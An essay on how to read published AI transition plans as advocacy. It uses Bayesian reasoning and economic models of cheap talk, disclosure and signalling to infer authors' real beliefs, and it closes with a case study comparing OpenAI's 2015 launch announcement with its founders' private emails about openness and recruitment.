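# AI transition plans as advocacy: what plans written to persuade reveal about their authors' beliefs

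## What AI transition plans are and whom they address

An AI transition plan is a published account of how the world, a state or a company should get from today's AI to superhuman AI, or avoid building it. Most of these plans end with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Companies, non-profit institutes and former laboratory employees write them, in forms ranging from blog posts to websites with a dozen technical supplements. Nearly all of their authors want a particular group of readers to do something, such as join a laboratory or negotiate a treaty. A plan is therefore evidence of what its authors believe, but it is hard to interpret because they also shaped it to influence readers.

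### The parts of a plan

A complete AI transition plan has four parts: a forecast of how AI will develop, a diagnosis of the danger, a recommendation, and an actor to carry it out. All four are easy to find in *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, released in July 2026. It forecasts that superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing decisive. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, gives the diagnosis in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026): AI progress outpaces any government's ability to respond, and the result is either extinction or permanent rule by a small oligarchy. American officials will not slow AI development alone, because they expect China to continue.

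The recommendation is a deal between the US and China. The two countries would trace the world's existing AI chips (the team estimates they could find 98.5 percent) and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, hold it for some years at about the level of the best human experts, and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make a superintelligence safe. Superintelligence would follow in 2040. The plan relies on the US government to act, and in particular on a president willing to offer Beijing the deal.

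Even careful readers can easily confuse a forecast with a recommendation. The AI Futures Project calls its text "a recommendation, not a prediction", but presents it as a year-by-year story, which also needs events that nobody recommends. In *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that many readers could not tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. He adds that the authors would prefer a slower handover of power to AI systems than the one in their scenario. The team concedes the point in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, a reply to a critic who had made the same complaint. It calls the ambiguity an inherent difficulty of the format and refers readers to a supplement on the plan's assumptions. A reader could therefore mistake the 2040 handover for the authors' ideal without anyone having intended to mislead them.

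Some plans have no outsider to win over. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* is a playbook for an imaginary AI developer called Magma, and its author explains that it is not meant to help a company justify its actions in public. Such texts are rare among the famous plans, most of which had readers to persuade. Six cases allow a comparison between what the authors published and other evidence of what they thought:

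- OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with a public promise to benefit humanity, and its founders' private emails from those years later came out in a lawsuit.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence to kill everyone, has made a policy of telling policymakers so; its governance researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose the terms of a halt.
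- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series that urges the United States to reach superintelligence ahead of China.
- *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, borrows the language of nuclear deterrence and has states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance.
- *AI 2027* (2025) is the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, which ends in one version with human extinction and in the other with a narrow escape.
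- Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has explained to the public, to investors and to Congress why a firm worried about AI should build it.

### Cruxes, and why people look for them in plans

A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's recommendation. A glossary entry by Bensinger, Arnold and gjm defines it more broadly, as any belief whose loss would change one's mind a lot about another belief. Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux* uses the example of school dress codes. A teacher might support them because she thinks they reduce distraction and soften class differences between pupils. Good evidence that they do neither might lead her to stop supporting them, or might make her notice that she had some other reason all along.

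The recommendation that the United States build superintelligence before China does probably depends on the belief that whoever builds it can keep it under control. If the builders will lose control of it, winning the race gains them nothing, and an advocate who came to think so would presumably want a halt instead. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues) sorts published expert opinion into camps and finds that two of them, "dominance" and "extinction", disagree about whether anyone will find a way to control AI in time. The two camps largely agree about how fast AI will improve and how powerful it will become.

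Finding the crux of a policy disagreement turns it into a question that someone could investigate, and plans seem like a good place to look for one. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, writing on behalf of his colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, praised OpenAI for publishing its plan for making AI safe, though both men disagreed with it, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. He reasoned that to write a plan, an organisation has to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where outsiders can find the inconsistencies.

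Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* lists the conditions under which each of five strategies could work. American dominance, the strategy he associates with *Situational Awareness*, needs either a large lead over rivals or AI systems that are easy to control. A negotiated moratorium makes most sense if control is very hard and if safety research can advance without more capable AI. A strategy of hardening society against attack needs defences to improve faster than weapons. Because easy control favours dominance and hard control favours the moratorium, a reader can reasonably mark the difficulty of control as a crux between them.

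All this works if the authors wrote down what they believe. Sabien designed his method for two people who both want to find out who is right, and he warns that people who are trying to win have a reason to hide the structure of their beliefs. They may bury the real crux among eleven supporting points so that an opponent wastes effort on the other ten. A plan written to persuade officials or investors is much closer to an attempt to win than to a shared effort to find out who is right.

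A reader can treat a plan as a report of what its author believes, or as advocacy, with content the author chose for its effect on a particular audience. The difference matters most when two plans disagree. Two people with identical views about control could write conflicting plans, one for generals and one for safety researchers, and someone who read both as reports would wrongly conclude that the two people deeply disagreed.

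The survey of doctrines by Amadori and colleagues gives an example of this problem. They cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, under three different views: his text on export controls for the dominance view, his estimate of a 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe for the extinction view, and his optimistic essay on AI's benefits for the view that AI will replace much human work but leave the world order intact. They explain that many experts hedge. That may be right, but Amodei may also have held one set of beliefs and written for different audiences. The survey alone is not enough to settle which explanation is right, and its authors are not neutral either, since they work at ControlAI, which campaigns for a global prohibition on superintelligence, and at Conjecture, an AI company.

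### Four ways a text can differ from a belief

Take an invented economist called Hall. She thinks superintelligence will probably arrive within five years and puts the chance that it kills everyone at 30 percent. For that reason she wants the government to license large AI training runs, and she writes a plan for a parliamentary committee on industry. Her text could depart from her beliefs in these ways:

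- Omission is leaving out a belief that bears on the recommendation. Hall makes the case for licences and never mentions extinction.
- Reframing is giving a recommendation a reason the reader accepts in place of the author's main reason. Hall writes that licensed laboratories would be harder for foreign spies to rob. She believes this, but she would want licences in a world without spies.
- A change of emphasis keeps everything in and alters the proportions. Hall spends nine pages on lost jobs, which hardly worry her, and one paragraph on loss of control.
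- A false statement is one the author disbelieves. Hall writes that she expects no superintelligence this century.

Only the false statement is a lie on the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out. On that definition, to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes is false, intending that person to believe it. Hall's omission is not a lie because it is not a statement. A true sentence that she picks because it will mislead, which philosophers call a palter, is not a lie either. Some critics of the definition count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* classes misleading truths and deliberate withholding as deception rather than lying. Whether Hall deceives anyone by omission depends on her purpose. She may want the committee to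 conclude that extinction is not on her mind, or she may have left it out only because she had ten pages. Reframing comes closest to lying, since Hall can truthfully say "one reason for licences is espionage" but not "the reason for licences is espionage".

Real examples are harder to classify. Alexander says, speaking only for himself, that the AI Futures Project moved its account of how people would divide up the galaxies out of the main text of Plan A because the team worried that Washington policymakers would "get weirded out". The account is still publicly available in an epilogue and a supplement, so the move is an omission for readers who stop at the main text but a change of emphasis for those who continue. Alexander also mentions that somebody warned him against the term "UBI" (universal basic income). Plan A calls its payment a "citizen's dividend", which changes the label but not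 the policy. Even Bensinger, in the post that asks laboratories to publish their plans, grants that they may want to stay vague about good but strange ideas that a public document has no room to defend.

### The audiences

What an author leaves out or recasts depends on who is reading, what that reader can give, and what would make that reader stop.

Recruits can give years of skilled work. Parikh observes that people redirect their careers, join a project or abandon one because of something they read online. It is harder to document what puts them off. A researcher with several job offers will presumably discount a plan that reads like an advertisement, and will want to know why joining a dangerous enterprise would make it safer.

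Investors pay for AI companies' chips and salaries, and they have little reason to support a plan that would reduce their returns if it succeeded. The AI Futures Project is not raising money from them, so it can say openly that its policies would dramatically cut AI companies' profits. A founder who is raising money would find it hard to open with that claim, even if she agreed with it.

Security officials control secrecy rules, export restrictions and, in extreme cases, the use of force. They tend to reject anything that relies on trusting a rival. Mowshowitz says he has always hated the framing of a race with China, but he thinks a plan has to acknowledge it because people in Washington think and talk that way and would dismiss a plan that didn't. He credits the point to Thomas Larsen, one of Plan A's authors. This shows that at least one author had considered how readers would react to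 the framing, though not that the authors disbelieve in the race.

Legislators can hold hearings, give public support and eventually pass laws. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is the most detailed account of them. She briefed UK parliamentarians for ControlAI between late 2024 and May 2025, and found that 80 to 85 percent of them knew AI only slightly, mostly from occasional use of chatbots. They had few staff and little time, were confused by jargon, and were reluctant to back a case they could not explain in their own words. Some suspected that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment, a suspicion that public writing aimed at investors can encourage.

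People also misjudge what legislators will reject. Advisers told García Martínez's team at the start that no lawmaker would sign a statement about extinction, but by her count one in three of those she met did. ControlAI still varies its emphasis. Its *2025 Impact report* describes its coalition of more than 110 UK lawmakers as recognising superintelligence as a national security threat, while García Martínez describes her supporters as acknowledging a risk of extinction, and both descriptions can be true of the same people.

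The public's attention puts some pressure on everybody else, which is why García Martínez takes opinion polls into her meetings. But the public has little patience, and Mowshowitz expects that most people who encounter Plan A will never read it and will remember a few sentences at most. Many also find the premise hard to believe when the AI they know is a clumsy customer-service bot.

These audiences overlap. Millions of people read *AI 2027*, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance was one of them. A commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum writes that they have always struggled to work out who such scenarios are for, given how strange parts of them would look to a politician. One answer is that a text on the open web reaches all the audiences at once, and the author has to decide whose objections matter most.

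### Sincere advocacy

An author can sincerely believe every sentence of a plan and still have chosen those sentences for their effect. García Martínez describes her work as honest and direct, and nothing in her account suggests otherwise. She also opens with the list of Nobel laureates and chief executives who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk, because the claim invites disbelief when a campaigner makes it without support. She explains the technical worry behind it afterwards. She advises keeping about 80 percent of a pitch fixed, experimenting with the rest, and refining it according to what resonates. Across seventy briefings, this process selects statements for their effect on listeners, whether or not they are true. The last parliamentarian she briefed may have heard nothing that García Martínez doubted, but much of it may have been included because it had persuaded earlier listeners.

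## What a persuasive text can show about its author's beliefs

A sentence in a plan is evidence of its author's belief only to the extent that an author without that belief would have been less likely to write it. Hall, the invented economist, would tell her parliamentary committee that AI matters to the economy whether or not she feared extinction, so her saying it is not evidence either way about that fear. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral when it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and so leaves a reader's opinion unchanged.

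### The rule, with numbers

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising an opinion in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

P(belief | text) ∝ P(belief) × P(text | belief, audience)

A reader can use Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that an author holds a belief, given what she wrote. The reader starts with an estimate made before reading the text and multiplies it by the probability that an author with that belief would write this text for this audience. The reader then does the same calculation for an author who does not hold the belief, and divides each result by the sum of the two.

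Suppose a plan contains the sentence "a moratorium is not viable", and the reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that the author believes it. On the report reading, which treats a plan as a statement of what its author thinks, an author who believes the sentence would write it with probability 0.9, and one who doesn't would write it with probability 0.1. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.05, so the reader's probability that the author believes the sentence rises to 0.45/0.50, or 0.9.

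Now suppose the author is writing for security officials who would stop reading anyone who took a moratorium seriously. A believer still writes the sentence with probability 0.9, but an author who privately favours a moratorium might also write it, with probability 0.6, to get a hearing for the rest of her plan. Multiplying by the prior of 0.5 gives 0.45 and 0.30, so the reader's probability that the author believes the sentence is 0.6. This is the advocacy reading, under which the same words are only weak evidence of the author's belief.

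The table adds two more cases, each starting from 0.5.

| What the author wrote | Probability if she holds the belief | Probability if she does not | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A moratorium is not viable", on the report reading | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| The same sentence, for readers who would dismiss a moratorium | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| A sentence the audience dislikes | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
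| Nothing about loss of control (the belief is that it worries her) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The disliked sentence might be "the government should prepare to halt AI development", addressed to the same officials. Most authors who believe it would leave it out, so their probability of including it is only 0.3 in the table. But hardly anyone who disbelieved it would include it, and the estimate depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 15 to 1. So a sentence that few authors would write, whatever they believe, can be the best evidence in the plan.

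Silence about a risk is weaker evidence of an author's beliefs than most people think. An author who does not worry about losing control of AI will usually not mention it, but a worried author may also leave it out because the committee came to hear about industry. Given the numbers in the table, a reader who finds nothing about loss of control should still think there is more than one chance in three that the author worries about it. This estimate also depends heavily on the audience. A worried author writing for safety researchers might leave the subject out with a probability of only 0.1, and the probability that a silent author is worried would then fall to 0.1.

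Repeating a claim adds little evidence about whether its author believes it. An author who has decided to reassure the officials will do it on every page, so after her first sentence against a moratorium, another nine are nearly certain whatever she believes. Treating the ten sentences as independent evidence, each with the ratio of 0.9 to 0.6, would wrongly move the odds from even to more than 50 to 1.

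Often the reader cannot tell whether an author is reporting or advocating. If he thinks the two equally likely, he can average 0.1 and 0.6, the probabilities that a non-believer would write the sentence about the moratorium in each case, to get 0.35. After reading that sentence, he would then put the probability that the author is a believer at 0.72.

### Cheap talk

These probabilities ought to depend on what the author wants from the reader, and economists have modeled how. The simplest models concern cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check. Hall's statement that she puts the chance of extinction at 30 percent is cheap talk, because nobody can check whether she believes it.

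*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) uses the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability when the employer does not. If she would enjoy a demanding job only if she had the ability to do it, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the job regardless because it pays better, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing from the claim. Persuasive writing mostly falls between these two cases. For example, Hall and the committee both want to avoid a catastrophe, but she would accept a higher economic cost to do so than they would.

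*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) covers the case in between, where the two sides' interests partly align. In Hall's case, the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, and before anyone investigates, every value is equally likely. Hall knows the number and the committee does not. The committee chooses how strict regulation will be, from 0 to 1, and wants the strictness to equal the danger. Its loss is the square of the gap between them, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. Hall's loss is the same, except that she wants the strictness to exceed the danger by a fixed amount b, her bias. Both sides know b.

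Suppose b is 0.1 and the committee believed any exact number Hall gave. She would add 0.1 to the true number. The committee knows this and would subtract 0.1, so she would add 0.2, and exact numbers would soon mean nothing.

Vague words work better. Suppose Hall can say only "low", for a danger below 0.3, or "high", for one above it. The committee responds to "low" with a strictness of 0.15, the middle of that range, and to "high" with 0.65. If the danger is really 0.2, Hall wants a strictness of 0.3. "High" would overshoot that by 0.35, while "low" falls short by only 0.15, so she truthfully says "low". At a danger of exactly 0.3 she wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both responses, so she does not care which word she uses. Above 0.3 she prefers "high", which is also true. She would still like to exaggerate slightly, but she can exaggerate only by saying "high" when the danger is below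 0.3, and that would make the committee much stricter than she wants.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives the general condition for where the cut-offs fall, which implies that each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b. With two messages, the lower range ends at 1/2 − 2b, which is 0.3 when b is 0.1. A third message is possible only if b is below 1/12, or about 0.083, so at a bias of 0.1 Hall can use at most two. At a bias of 0.01, she could use seven. At 0.25 or above, the lower range disappears and her words convey no information. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such solutions exist, but confirmed the theorem with a corrected proof.

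Hearing only "low" or "high" still helps the committee considerably, reducing its average squared error from 0.083 with no advice to 0.031. The vagueness also hurts Hall, since the committee's mistakes hurt her as much as they hurt its members. If she could commit to giving the exact number, she would be better off on average, even though she would lose the chance to exaggerate.

### What bias means for the author of a plan

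In this model, bias is the gap between what the author wants the reader to do and what the reader would choose knowing everything the author knows. Its size doesn't depend on whether the author is right about AI, but it does vary with the reader. A founder who needs money probably has a large bias towards investors and a small one towards a co-founder with the same shares and the same hopes.

The general lesson of *Cheap Talk* (Krishna and Morgan, 2018) is that the more biased an expert is, the noisier the information. Readers of a plan should therefore treat its precise numbers as rough indications of what its author believes. If an author who wants strict regulation puts the chance of extinction at 30 percent, a reader with no other evidence can reasonably infer that she thinks the danger is high, but should not make much of the difference between her 30 percent and another advocate's 40.

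Listeners could also ignore advocates altogether, and the theory always allows this. If the committee ignores everything Hall says, she may as well say anything, and if her statements are arbitrary, the committee is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this outcome babbling. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd when speaker and listener share a language and have enough interests in common. In their account, people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" Lawmakers who suspect technology executives of hyping the danger are right to ask this, but they still have to work out the answer. Farrell and Rabin also think people seem to lie less than game theory implies they should. They cite a bargaining experiment in which people who were free to talk did better than the theoretical maximum for ruthless players, and take it as a sign that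 some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them.

A persuader's comparison of two things can be credible even when claims about each one alone are not. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who gains only if the buyer takes one of them. The buyer would have no reason to believe praise for both, but the seller can credibly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, if Hall wants licences and does not mind which danger persuades the committee, it can believe her when she ranks spies above lost jobs. But this result is fragile. Her ranking may not reflect her beliefs if one danger is easier to sell to a committee on industry, or if she has even a small reason of her own to prefer talking about it.

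### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is a claim that harms the author's standing or purpose with her intended reader. The cheap-talk model gives some support to the common view that such statements deserve belief. Suppose the committee has been ignoring Hall and has settled on a strictness of 0.5, but the danger is in fact 0. With her bias of 0.1, Hall wants a strictness of 0.1, so 0.5 is far too strict even for her. If she could convince the committee that the danger is 0, it would choose 0, which she much prefers to 0.5. She would have the same preference at a higher danger only if it were below 0.15. The committee can therefore conclude from her confession that the danger is small, though perhaps not exactly 0.

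The disliked sentence in the table works the same way, but a reader has to check that the intended audience really would dislike it. The AI Futures Project's admission that its policies would cut AI companies' profits would be a statement against interest in a pitch to investors, but it probably put off few of the readers the organisation was addressing, and some of them may even like the plan better for it.

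Concessions can also be tactical. If readers reward authors who admit weaknesses, an author has a reason to admit harmless ones, and the 0.02 in the table rises. At 0.1, the reader's estimate would be 0.75 instead of 0.94. The best evidence of an author's beliefs comes from concessions that would have made the plan fail if the audience had taken them seriously.

### When silence is bad news

Leaving a checkable fact out of a plan, such as a company's safety budget or a test result, can reveal much more than leaving out a belief. Milgrom modelled a salesman who may hide facts about his product but cannot misstate them, because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. He showed that the buyer will assume that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. He credits Sanford Grossman with essentially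 the same argument.

Imagine five AI laboratories that devote 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of their computing power to safety research. Anyone can check a published figure, and customers prefer a high one. If nobody published, customers would assume the average, 10 percent, for every laboratory. The laboratories at 15 and 20 percent would gain by publishing, so they do. The average among the remaining three is 5 percent, so the laboratory at 10 percent now gains by publishing too. The average then falls to 2.5 percent, so the laboratory at 5 percent publishes, and customers can infer that the last laboratory's figure is 0.

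Milgrom acknowledges that this depends on the extreme assumption that the buyer can verify the facts and detect when the salesman is withholding something. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out two theories of why managers withhold information whose release would not reduce their firms' earnings. One of them drops Milgrom's assumption by supposing that investors do not know whether the manager has any information to disclose. A manager with bad news can then pass for one with no news, so the reasoning that forced everybody to speak no longer holds.

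How far it breaks down depends on how many laboratories have no score. Suppose test scores would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but half the laboratories have never run the test. Laboratories with scores below about 0.41 can stay silent, and customers will estimate a silent laboratory's score at 0.41, not far below the average of 0.5. If only one laboratory in ten has not run the test, the figure falls to 0.24. It reaches 0 only when customers know that every laboratory has a score.

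Most silence in plans is closer to Dye's case than to Milgrom's, because readers do not know whether the author has a view to disclose. An economist who writes forty pages on AI and growth without mentioning loss of control may not have thought about it, may have dismissed it, or may have left it for another audience. A laboratory that has spent years on the problem does have a view, so its silence is more informative. But Milgrom's argument also requires that readers can verify what is disclosed, and they could not verify what the laboratory told them about its beliefs.

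Limited space weakens the inference further. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those he heard. A legislator with ten minutes is in the same position. He can infer that the arguments Hall left out would have impressed him less than the ones she used, but not that they matter less to her.

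### Costly acts and legal penalties

Dye noted in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) that many studies assume announcements are not credible unless costly signals accompany them. The idea goes back to Michael Spence, whose 1973 paper on job markets treated higher education as a way for talented workers to show employers their talent. In his account, education works as a signal because studying is harder for less talented workers, whether or not they learn anything useful.

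Suppose employers pay an extra 10,000 dollars to workers they think are able, and a year of study costs able workers the equivalent of 5,000 dollars in money and effort and less able workers 12,000. If employers pay the extra only to people who have studied for a year, only able workers will study. Economists call this a separating equilibrium (Sobel 2007, *Signaling Games*). If the year cost everyone 5,000 dollars, everyone would study, and studying would reveal nothing about ability. An expensive act is evidence of a belief only if it would have cost a non-believer more or brought her less.

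An author who gives up a well-paid job to publish a warning about AI passes this test better than one who publishes the same warning as part of her job. If a believer would resign with probability 0.1 and a non-believer with probability 0.01, a resignation raises the probability that the author is a believer from 0.5 to 0.91. But the reader should find out what else the author gained, since a resignation can bring fame or a better job, and people leave employers for many reasons. Staying in the job is only weak evidence of disbelief, because most believers stay too. On the same numbers, it lowers the probability only from 0.5 to 0.48.

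The law can penalize false statements even when speaking carries no penalty in itself. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* analyses speakers who can lie but incur a penalty for it, and finds that they inflate their claims and reveal only part of what they know. Liability should have a similar effect. It makes an author less likely to write something she thinks is false, which makes plain factual claims more credible. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, was written under such liability.

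Liability has less effect on the other ways a text can depart from its author's beliefs. A company that fears lawsuits can still choose which true statement to put first, and it can leave things out unless a rule requires disclosure. Fear of lawsuits may also produce warnings that nobody at the company takes seriously. If lawyers would list a danger whether or not the executives believed in it, its inclusion is almost no evidence of what the executives believe.

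### Where the models fit plans badly

The models so far have one author and one reader, but a plan on the open web reaches officials, investors and recruits at once. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that adding an audience can make a speaker more or less credible. For example, a founder might know whether AI will be easy or hard to control. Investors like to hear that it is easy, while recruits who want to work on safety like to hear that it is hard. If she spoke to each group privately, she would tell it what it likes to hear regardless of the truth, so neither could believe her.

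In a public text she has to tell both groups the same thing. Suppose that when control is hard, hiding this from investors is worth 1 to her and telling the recruits the truth is worth 3, while when control is easy, telling investors the truth is worth 3 and misleading the recruits is worth 1. She then does better by being honest in both cases, so the public text is credible even though she could convince neither group in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline and suggest that a politician with liberal and conservative constituents may be in the same position.

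A second audience can also make an author less honest. If it were worth 5 to her to mislead investors when control is hard, she would publish the claim that control is easy whether or not it was true. If she also had good reason to be honest with recruits in private, her letters to them would be more informative than her published plan. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. In their model, a speaker who can inform both audiences in private can also inform them in public, and Goltsman and Pavlov (2008), in *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences*, reach a matching result in a version of Crawford and Sobel's model. When the speaker can prove her claims, however, *Lobbying with two audiences* finds that she may reveal everything to each audience in private but not in public. So a reader cannot assume that private texts are always franker than public ones, and has to ask what the author wanted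 from each group.

Authors also have reputations, which Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave out of their model. Someone who expects to publish for another twenty years will hesitate to publish a forecast she doesn't believe if it has a date attached, because readers will compare it with events. Reputation is a weaker check on claims that may never be tested, such as "a moratorium is not viable", since a moratorium may never be tried. An author may also leave a claim in print after she stops believing it, if changing her mind in public would embarrass her. An author who repeats a pitch for years may come to believe it, in which case the text matches her belief even though she made the pitch before she believed it.

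The cheap-talk model also assumes that the reader knows the author's bias. Readers of a plan have to infer what its author wants partly from the plan itself, and they may get it wrong. Authors also misjudge readers. An author who trusted the early advice to ControlAI, that no lawmaker would sign a statement about extinction, might have left the subject out for readers who would have accepted it. Her omission would be good evidence that she expected lawmakers to reject the subject, but poor evidence of her own views on extinction.

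Finally, the probabilities are guesses, because nobody has measured how often a person who favours a moratorium tells security officials that it is not viable. If that probability is 0.4 instead of 0.6, a reader's estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.69 after reading the sentence, and if it is 0.8, only to 0.53. The estimate for the disliked sentence is especially sensitive, because it depends on a very small number that is hard to judge. A reader can avoid some of the guessing by finding authors whose support for a moratorium is known from other texts and counting how many of them wrote for officials that it was not viable. The reader can also compare what one author wrote for officials with what the same author wrote for people who did not object to a moratorium.

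## OpenAI's founding promise and its founders' private emails

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued the lab in 2024 over its shift towards profit. Both sides then released emails, mostly from 2015 to 2019, when the founders were also presenting their plan to the public.

### The public promise

In its December 2015 launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) presented itself as a non-profit that would develop AI to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, signed the text. They wrote that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Donors including Musk and his co-chair Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had committed $1 billion.

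Some journalists took this as a firmer promise than it was. Higginbotham (2015) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI would make any advances public, but a laboratory can encourage publication and still withhold some results. The founders had also hinted at a limit. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy of the press release that Conn posted on launch day (*OpenAI Announced*, 2015). The phrase on OpenAI's website now ends at "as possible".

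### Writing for recruits

The founders wrote the announcement mainly for people they wanted to hire. Brockman sent Musk a draft in November 2015 and said it had to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wanted something for the general public too, but on 8 December he told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent".

OpenAI's founders needed a good pitch because they were offering less money than their competitors. OpenAI first offered salaries of $175,000, while one member of the founding team had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. Musk admitted in his draft of the opening paragraphs that the pay was low, but the published version has "the work is difficult" instead. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, was about to make his new staff large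 counteroffers. The founders did not rely on the mission alone to keep people, and OpenAI raised everyone's salary by $100,000 the next day.

The announcement also leaves out Google. Altman first proposed the project to Musk in May 2015, writing that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Readers of the announcement learned only that the world would need a leading institution willing to put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest. The founders omitted rivalry with Google, a large part of their reason for starting OpenAI, and reframed the project by giving a public-spirited reason instead. They had an obvious motive, since Brockman wanted OpenAI to enter the field as a neutral group and Google employed some of the people he hoped to recruit.

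The $1 billion funding commitment comes closest to a false statement. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He said the commitment was real and promised to cover whatever the other donors did not. OpenAI (2024) later reported that the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. Musk chose the figure for its effect, but the others had his written promise and could have believed the figure, in which case announcing it was not a lie.

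### The email of January 2016

Three weeks after the launch, someone wrote to Musk warning that open-sourcing AI could be very dangerous, and linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by Scott Alexander, who later wrote some of Plan A. Musk forwarded the message to the other founders, and Sutskever answered within an hour.

Sutskever began by summarising the essay's argument about a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes vastly more capable. If that happens, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then a laboratory that open-sources everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He then gave his own view that, as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, "but it's totally OK to not share the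 science". He added in parentheses that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

In the announcement, the founders did not mention that they expected to share less as AI advanced. They also presented publishing as part of serving humanity, while the only reason Sutskever gave Musk for sharing everything at that stage was that it helped with hiring. Their statements about publishing were not false, since they did intend to publish at first.

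This is a single email from one founder, Sutskever, who may also have been trying to persuade. He was reassuring Musk, a worried donor who had recently said that the point of the announcement was to attract talent, so he had reason to think Musk would like the argument about recruitment. But the founders had reservations about openness before this email. In June 2015 Altman proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", and Musk agreed. In November Altman planned to require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and to mention the rule in researchers' contracts. If he did, recruits knew more about the limits of openness than newspaper readers did.

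The founders were also willing to tell the press about those limits. In March 2016 a fact-checker for Wired asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted a reply, which Musk approved, saying that doing so was the best approach for now, but that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Neither Brockman's draft nor the announcement mentioned recruitment.

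### The apparent crux on openness

A reader in 2016 who compared the announcement with Alexander's essay would probably have concluded that the two sides disagreed about whether sharing AI research makes the world safer. Suppose he started with a probability of 0.5 that the founders thought sharing would stay safe even when AI was close to human level. If he thought founders would promise openness with probability 0.9 if they believed this and 0.2 if they didn't, the announcement would raise his estimate to 0.82. But a laboratory that needed to hire researchers who like to publish might make the promise with probability 0.8 even without the belief, in which case his estimate should rise only to 0.53.

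Sutskever agreed with the critics that openness should decrease as AI approached. He may have disagreed with them about how soon that would be, how likely a hard takeoff was, or whether a laboratory that had hired people by promising openness could later withdraw it. He seems to have supported sharing everything in 2016 mainly because he believed it attracted researchers. That was the reason he gave Musk, and it depended on good researchers caring about publishing.

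The decision to found OpenAI depended on two other beliefs, that nobody could stop the development of AI and that Google would otherwise build it first. Musk felt strongly about the second. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Convincing him that DeepMind could be trusted would have done more to change his mind about the project than convincing him that open-sourcing was dangerous.

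The founders favored spreading power widely both in public and in private. Altman told Musk in June 2015 that using AI to empower individuals was "the distributed version of the future that seems the safest". Brockman wrote in a draft for Wired that many AI agents of similar ability could keep a bad one in check. The announcement likewise described AI as an extension of individual human wills. People can hold that view and still want to keep the science secret, as long as they give the public access to the results.

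### Money and control in 2017

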